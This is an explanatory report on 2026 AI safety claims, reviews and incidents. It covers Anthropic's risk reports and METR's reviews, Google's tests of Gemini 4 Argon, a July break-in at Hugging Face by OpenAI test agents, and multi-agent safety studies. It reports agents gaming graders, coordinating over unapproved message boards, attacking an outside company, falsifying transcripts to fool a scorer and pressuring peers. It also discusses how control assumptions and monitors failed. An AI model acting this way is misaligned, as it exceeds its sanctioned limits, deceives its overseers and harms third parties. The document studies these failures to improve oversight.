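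The two organisations thus reach the same rating for different reasons, and the difference will matter for later models. Suppose a model that tried to cause a catastrophe would succeed 1 time in 1,000. The risk is then at most 1 in 1,000, even if the model is certain to try. If a later model would succeed 1 time in 10, the same limit holds only if the chance of an attempt is no more than 1 in 100. On METR's reading, the alignment evidence was never strong enough to support such a figure, so the claim of low risk no longer holds once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe. Readers who accepted the earlier claim because of the alignment evidence may therefore accept the later one when, on METR's reading, they should not.

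Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check whether the company's account of its tests was accurate. In 2025, METR's follow-up questions had changed an important answer. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. However, readers would never see a vetoed review, so they cannot tell from published reviews how much the veto matters. METR expects different terms for future work.

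METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. Five days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones.

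That part of the Risk Report also relies on an inability, since Anthropic argues that its models cannot yet replace all its research staff. One test measures how often a model can find the cause of problems from Anthropic's own past work, leaving out those that an earlier model already solved reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its researchers. The 85% threshold is a judgement, but outsiders can use it to tell when the claim may soon stop being true. The misalignment section has no comparable figure for covert capabilities.

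Readers did not necessarily learn more when a reviewer had more access. METR's accompanying assessment was based on extensive access, but Anthropic redacted parts of it to avoid helping other developers, so readers could see only some of the evidence behind it. They could read the whole of another review that was based on little access.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should for now concentrate on producing and publishing concrete evidence rather than on verifying companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks those claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, if Anthropic and METR both called a risk "low", but Anthropic meant a chance of 1 in 1,000 and METR meant 1 in 50, they would appear to agree while their estimates differed by a factor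 of 20.

### Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon

Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon includes direct tests of what the model tends to do. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring when testers put it in situations designed to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, though, it tried to game its grading. In Anthropic's terms, Google found some fairly mild misalignment and, where it looked, no sign of a more dangerous kind.

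A model might pass such a test because it is unwilling to sabotage the monitoring, because it is unable to, or because it suspects a test. The result is most informative about willingness if the model can carry out the sabotage but cannot recognise the situation as artificial. This combination tends to become rarer as models improve, because those that get better at sabotage often get better at recognising tests too. Google's earlier safety case for Gemini models addressed part of this problem by testing stealth and situational awareness separately. Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning also helps, since testers need candid reasoning to tell why a model behaved well.

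Readers of Anthropic's report have to put more trust in a long argument, whereas Google's test results are easier to state and repeat. But those results cover only the situations that testers built, so someone still has to argue what they imply about the risk in real use.

The results also became outdated quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #192* that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which looked like a large leap, about two weeks after Argon. Mowshowitz thought this largely invalidated an analysis from earlier that month of Argon's safety documents, although the analysis could still serve as a starting point for Carbon.

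### What each claim would need for a more capable model

The claims fail in different places as capability grows, and some of the missing evidence would be easier to get than the rest.

| Claim | What a more capable model could take away | What the claim would then need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot, 2025 | Unreliability on long tasks; inability to hide reasoning | Tests hard enough to find an upper limit on tasks of tens or hundreds of hours, and trials with subtler planted flaws |
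| Anthropic on misalignment, August 2026 | Weak covert capabilities | Evidence of good motives that a model could not fake, or safeguards that hold against a model that is good at hiding |
| Anthropic on automated research, August 2026 | Inability to replace research staff | Precautions strong enough for research that AI largely carries out |
| Google on Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Inability to recognise a test | Tests that the new model cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence from its internal activity |

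METR recommended the harder capability tests in 2025, but its experience with Mythos 5 suggests that testers struggle to build them as fast as models improve. Even with perfect tests of that kind, a company would learn only when the old claim no longer held.

To replace the claim of inability in its August argument, Anthropic would need at least one kind of evidence or safeguard that still holds when covert capabilities improve. More behavioural tests are not enough, as the calculation above shows. Evidence from inside the model might be enough if a model cannot control its internal activity the way it can control its words. Strict limits on what a model can access might also be enough, but they would reduce the useful work Anthropic gets from its strongest models, which it wants to use for its own research.

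The company could measure how its safeguards perform against people or models playing a skilled adversary, and stop using a model once it becomes better at hiding than those stand-ins. Its current promise is less definite. For the pathway in which a model plants flaws in code to help its successors, the report states a belief that mitigation should be possible and that Anthropic would invest what it takes if required. Mowshowitz asks for an advance commitment that specifies when mitigation becomes necessary and what it would involve.

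## What the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents showed about the assumptions

About a month before Anthropic published its August estimate, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's test set-up was supposed to isolate each agent from the others and from outside systems. It therefore relied on assumptions about what the agents couldn't do, much like those in control proposals, and several of these assumptions were false.

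### The events of May to July

The fullest public account of the break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had used unapproved message boards during training since May. In the second week of July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks often looked for a way to cheat.

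On 8 July one such agent started a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began in earnest on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps.

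The known damage was small. Scientific American reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* adds that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently related to hacking benchmarks. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, and this continued after 13 July.

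### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research work on site for six days. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers.

The agents already had a way to produce answers that would pass, but they held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had reached those answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Inspecting the real scorer would not have revealed this danger, because the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about it.

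This resembles the reward-seeking that training can produce, but not perfectly. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this while it still had a chance of passing. But other agents looked for volunteers among those with little budget left, who had less to lose, and sometimes pressured them.

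The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an example from OpenAI in which an agent gave its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

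OpenAI and METR agreed that METR's findings would not cover how effective the safeguards were, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR could not run the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says any redaction important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

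### Which assumptions failed

| Assumption | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent is isolated from the others | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages | Failed |
| Agents cannot coordinate | Hundreds divided up work on shared projects | Failed |
| Agents cannot reach outside systems | About 700 took part in an attack on another company | Failed |
| Somebody will notice | Hugging Face detected the agents and cut them off | Held in part |

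Isolation and the lack of outside access are part of the setting, D, of a control claim. If the real setting has connections that the claim leaves out, the claim does not describe the system in use. Anthropic's supposedly offline security tests had a similar flaw.

Coordination also depends on the agents' abilities. Agents that share a channel still have to work out how to divide up the work, and these agents did so well enough to reach results that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of a random sample of 30 agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. The ceiling C is therefore too low if a company sets it by testing agents one at a time and then runs them where they can find each other.

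The last assumption held in the sense that somebody noticed the intrusion, but it was the victim, Hugging Face, that did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. These dates do not show when OpenAI first knew, and METR did not investigate that.

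Control proposals also assume that AI systems can't plan without readable reasoning, and this assumption held up much better. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and investigators could reconstruct their motives afterwards. But reading the transcripts took so long that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. A company would need a much cheaper and faster method to read everything its agents write and stop them in time.

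The agents' transcripts were also less reliable than their reasoning. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries the agents had falsified, though METR saw only small tests. Wherever the agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The episode is therefore little evidence of how well such agents could hide from human investigators if they tried.

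### The UN panel's reading

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, to assess AI. On 21 September the panel released its first thematic brief, which is about this incident. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

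OpenAI's agents went far outside their limits for several days, so by this definition OpenAI lost control of them. Other definitions give a different answer, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether this was a loss of control. The International AI Safety Report counts an incident as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining it, and Hugging Face found one within days. On the cost scale of Stix and colleagues, the July incident was almost certainly a deviation, since nothing suggests losses near $1.4 billion.

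Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, names three conditions that researchers had long feared in combination: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. In July all three were present in a real system. They correspond closely to motive, means and opportunity, which METR, in its May report, thought agents plausibly had for small rogue deployments. The break-in therefore matched a published warning fairly well.

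The panel's main conclusion is that stopping these agents does not show that people can stop more capable ones. A control claim applies only to agents below some ceiling C, and evidence about those agents cannot establish anything for certain about agents above it. The July agents were also easy to catch because they attacked in large numbers, targeted a company with its own security staff, and made little effort to hide from people. Later agents may be harder to monitor and better at concealing what they do, and the panel doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

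The same reasoning does not show that people will fail to stop more capable agents. The panel accepts this and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it does not find that uncertainty reassuring either.

### What failed, the precautions or the alignment?

This break-in probably would not have happened if any one of Bengio's three conditions had been missing, so everyone who blames one of them can point to a real failure. The practical disagreement is about which condition people can most reliably remove next time.

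Many security practitioners would start with the environment, because they think OpenAI neglected basic precautions and the agents did nothing very new. Recorded Future says the techniques were largely familiar from attacks by people. The UN panel also says the immediate lesson is about overlooked cybersecurity, but it considers the effect of training on agents' goals a more serious concern.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to that emphasis. They argue that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight primarily as a failure of alignment, and so presents corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. They want more attention to corporate liability, which existing law can already handle. They make a strong point about responsibility, because OpenAI chose the test, the agents and the safeguards. But a company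 that accepts full liability still has to know how to contain its agents, and a court can award damages only for harm that somebody can trace and repair.

Many safety researchers think the goals matter most. Nate Soares, who helped introduce the term "corrigible", told The Star, in *When AI goes rogue* (2026), that agents which seized internet access this time might next seize energy or computing power. He thinks alignment is an engineering problem that people can solve, but not quickly, and he wants a global agreement to slow AI development. Such an agreement would delay the remaining condition, capability. His forecast goes well beyond METR's evidence, which shows agents that pursued a passing score and, as far as their reasoning shows, little else.

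In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two camps. They are computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, whose risks people can manage without treating it as a separate and superintelligent species. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and they say known control methods would have prevented the break-in. But they do not think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They argue that control will keep pace only if companies and governments invest in research on better methods, tools that make existing methods usable, and changes within companies so that staff use these methods.

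Invented figures show why the last of these may matter most. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to break out, but the company sets it up properly in only 90% of its tests. About 11% of attempts then succeed. Improving the safeguard to stop 99.9% of attempts lowers the success rate only to about 10%, while setting up the original safeguard properly in 99% of tests lowers it to about 2%. A control claim therefore needs evidence that the safeguards G were in place and working, not just that somebody knows how to build them.

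Kapoor and Narayanan also expect an extra dollar spent on control to achieve more than one spent on alignment. Many safety researchers expect the reverse in the long run, because they think agents will learn to reason covertly and so become harder to control. The July evidence does not settle this disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as support for their view that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while agents are still far from causing serious harm and are bad at hiding their traces. That description fits these agents, but they were trying to fool a scorer and had little reason to hide from anyone else.

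Kapoor and Narayanan are unusually open about their own mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, before widespread release. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast abilities could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. Their admission about precautions is relevant to every control claim that assumes developers are diligent, including claims by people who are much more worried about AI than they are.

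### Containing agents and controlling them

After the summer's incidents, AI companies moved quickly to lock down their tests. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this leaves a gap in detection. People need to see what an AI system is doing to contain or control it, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

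Containment limits where an agent can go, but control also requires people to know what it is doing. Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a machine with no connection to anything else, and engineers copy its finished code out once a day. The agent cannot attack another company from that machine. But if nobody can tell that the code contains a hidden flaw, the engineers will copy the flaw out with the rest of the code.

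A machine with no connection contains an agent whether or not anyone is watching, so the claim that people cannot contain what they cannot see goes a little too far. But somebody has to verify that there is no connection. OpenAI and Anthropic each held a false belief about their tests, and monitoring is one way to discover such a mistake before an outsider does.

Before the break-in, in April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants responded to a simulated loss of control at a leading AI company. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current and near-future models. Such exercises can reveal gaps in response plans, such as people not knowing whom to call, but they cannot measure how often a real monitor would miss a real agent.

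### Are systems controlled one at a time?

Most definitions and tests of control concern a single system and its overseers, but the July break-in involved hundreds of agents. In another case, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated with other agents across test runs. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that making models well behaved one at a time is therefore not enough.

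Part of the difficulty is the number of agents. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering how to contact the others. If testers try 3,000 agents separately, they have a 74% chance of seeing no failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20,000 succeeds is 86%. If agents could not learn from each other, about two of them would make the discovery, and it might spread no further. Once one agent can tell the rest, the failures are no longer independent, and the average failure rate of a single agent is a poor guide to how the group will behave.

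Two studies from November 2026 tested groups of agents directly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of the same models on software and consulting tasks. The teams acted less safely, even though their members had the same alignment training as the single agents. One cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

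A team of agents can be less likely to catch a danger than one agent working alone. Suppose an agent working alone checks for the danger 90% of the time, but each agent in a team of five checks only 30% of the time because it relies on the others. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Each would have to check about 37% of the time for the team to match the single agent.

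Letting the agents chat as a group or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead restored roughly the safety of a single agent, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a shared document with the safety requirements. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

The break-in suggests a further limit on this remedy. OpenAI's agents actively helped one another rather than each leaving the problem to the others, and they had leaders who directed them towards cheating. A safety lead helps if it can be trusted and the others follow it, but good leadership also makes a group with a bad aim more effective at pursuing it.

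In the other study, the agents worked for different users rather than as a single team. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings in which several users shared something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. Using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, they compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everybody. The group did worse with separate agents in all four settings.

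The problems varied a good deal between models and settings. Some teams stalled as they grew. Some agents overrode requests from other people's users or made unsupported claims about them. None of this requires a hidden goal, and each agent may have been trying to serve its own user. If control means that people get the results they choose, every user can have an obedient agent and the group can still have less control than it would with one agent between them. (A single agent for everybody has an obvious drawback of its own, since somebody must decide whose wishes it puts first.)

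The remedies depended on the setting. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues prevented agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. Some failed orders would succeed on a second try by luck, so they compared the rule with running those orders again without it, and more of them succeeded with the rule. Software enforced the rule on the whole group, so it did not depend on any agent becoming better behaved.
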